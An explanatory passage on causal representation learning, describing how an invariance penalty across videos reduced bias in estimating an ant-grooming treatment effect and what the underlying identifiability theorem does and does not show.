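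An accurate classifier can still hide the effect of a treatment. Suppose treated ants groom in 30% of frames and untreated ants in 20%, so the true effect is ten percentage points. If the groups are equally large, a classifier that misses a third of the grooming by treated ants and makes no other mistakes is right in 95% of frames. But it detects grooming in 20% of frames in both groups, so the estimated effect is zero, a relative bias of 100%.

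Yao, Rancati and colleagues, in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, reduced this bias with a method from research on changing environments. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

total error over all experiments + λ × variance of the error between experiments.

Each video counts as a separate experiment. The penalty favours features that predict grooming equally well in every video over features that work only in some. In the setting where most videos had no labels, the relative bias, averaged over 20 training runs, fell from 100% without the penalty to 20% at λ = 100. Larger values of λ eventually made the predictions worse. Researchers need a small set of labelled frames to choose λ, and Yao and colleagues found this a reasonable but imperfect guide.

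The method applies a broader theorem. Suppose researchers know which datasets share some property of certain latent variables, such as their value or distribution. If an encoder preserves both that property and all the information in those variables, it recovers them as a block. The theorem generally does not identify the remaining variables. Yao and colleagues show that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases of the theorem.

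The shared property does not have to come from a causal intervention. In a chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, Yao and colleagues gave Z2 new random values but let Z3 keep responding to the old ones. No real intervention works like this, because changing a cause should change its effects. In their simulations, existing interventional methods could still use such data to identify variables, since the distributions of Z1 and Z3 had stayed the same. So even if a method recovered the variables, that would not show it had found the causal mechanisms, because finding the arrows requires further assumptions about causation.

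The ant result improves the estimate of a causal effect, but it is weak evidence about the representation. The classifier learned from human labels of grooming, so it did not have to discover that variable. The effect is also a single number, which many representations can estimate correctly. For example, if grooming occurs in 30% of frames with treated ants and 20% with untreated ones, a classifier that finds it in 45% and 35% still gives the correct difference of ten points. The estimate can also be correct if the classifier's features mix grooming with the lighting, as long as the lighting causes the same average error in both groups.
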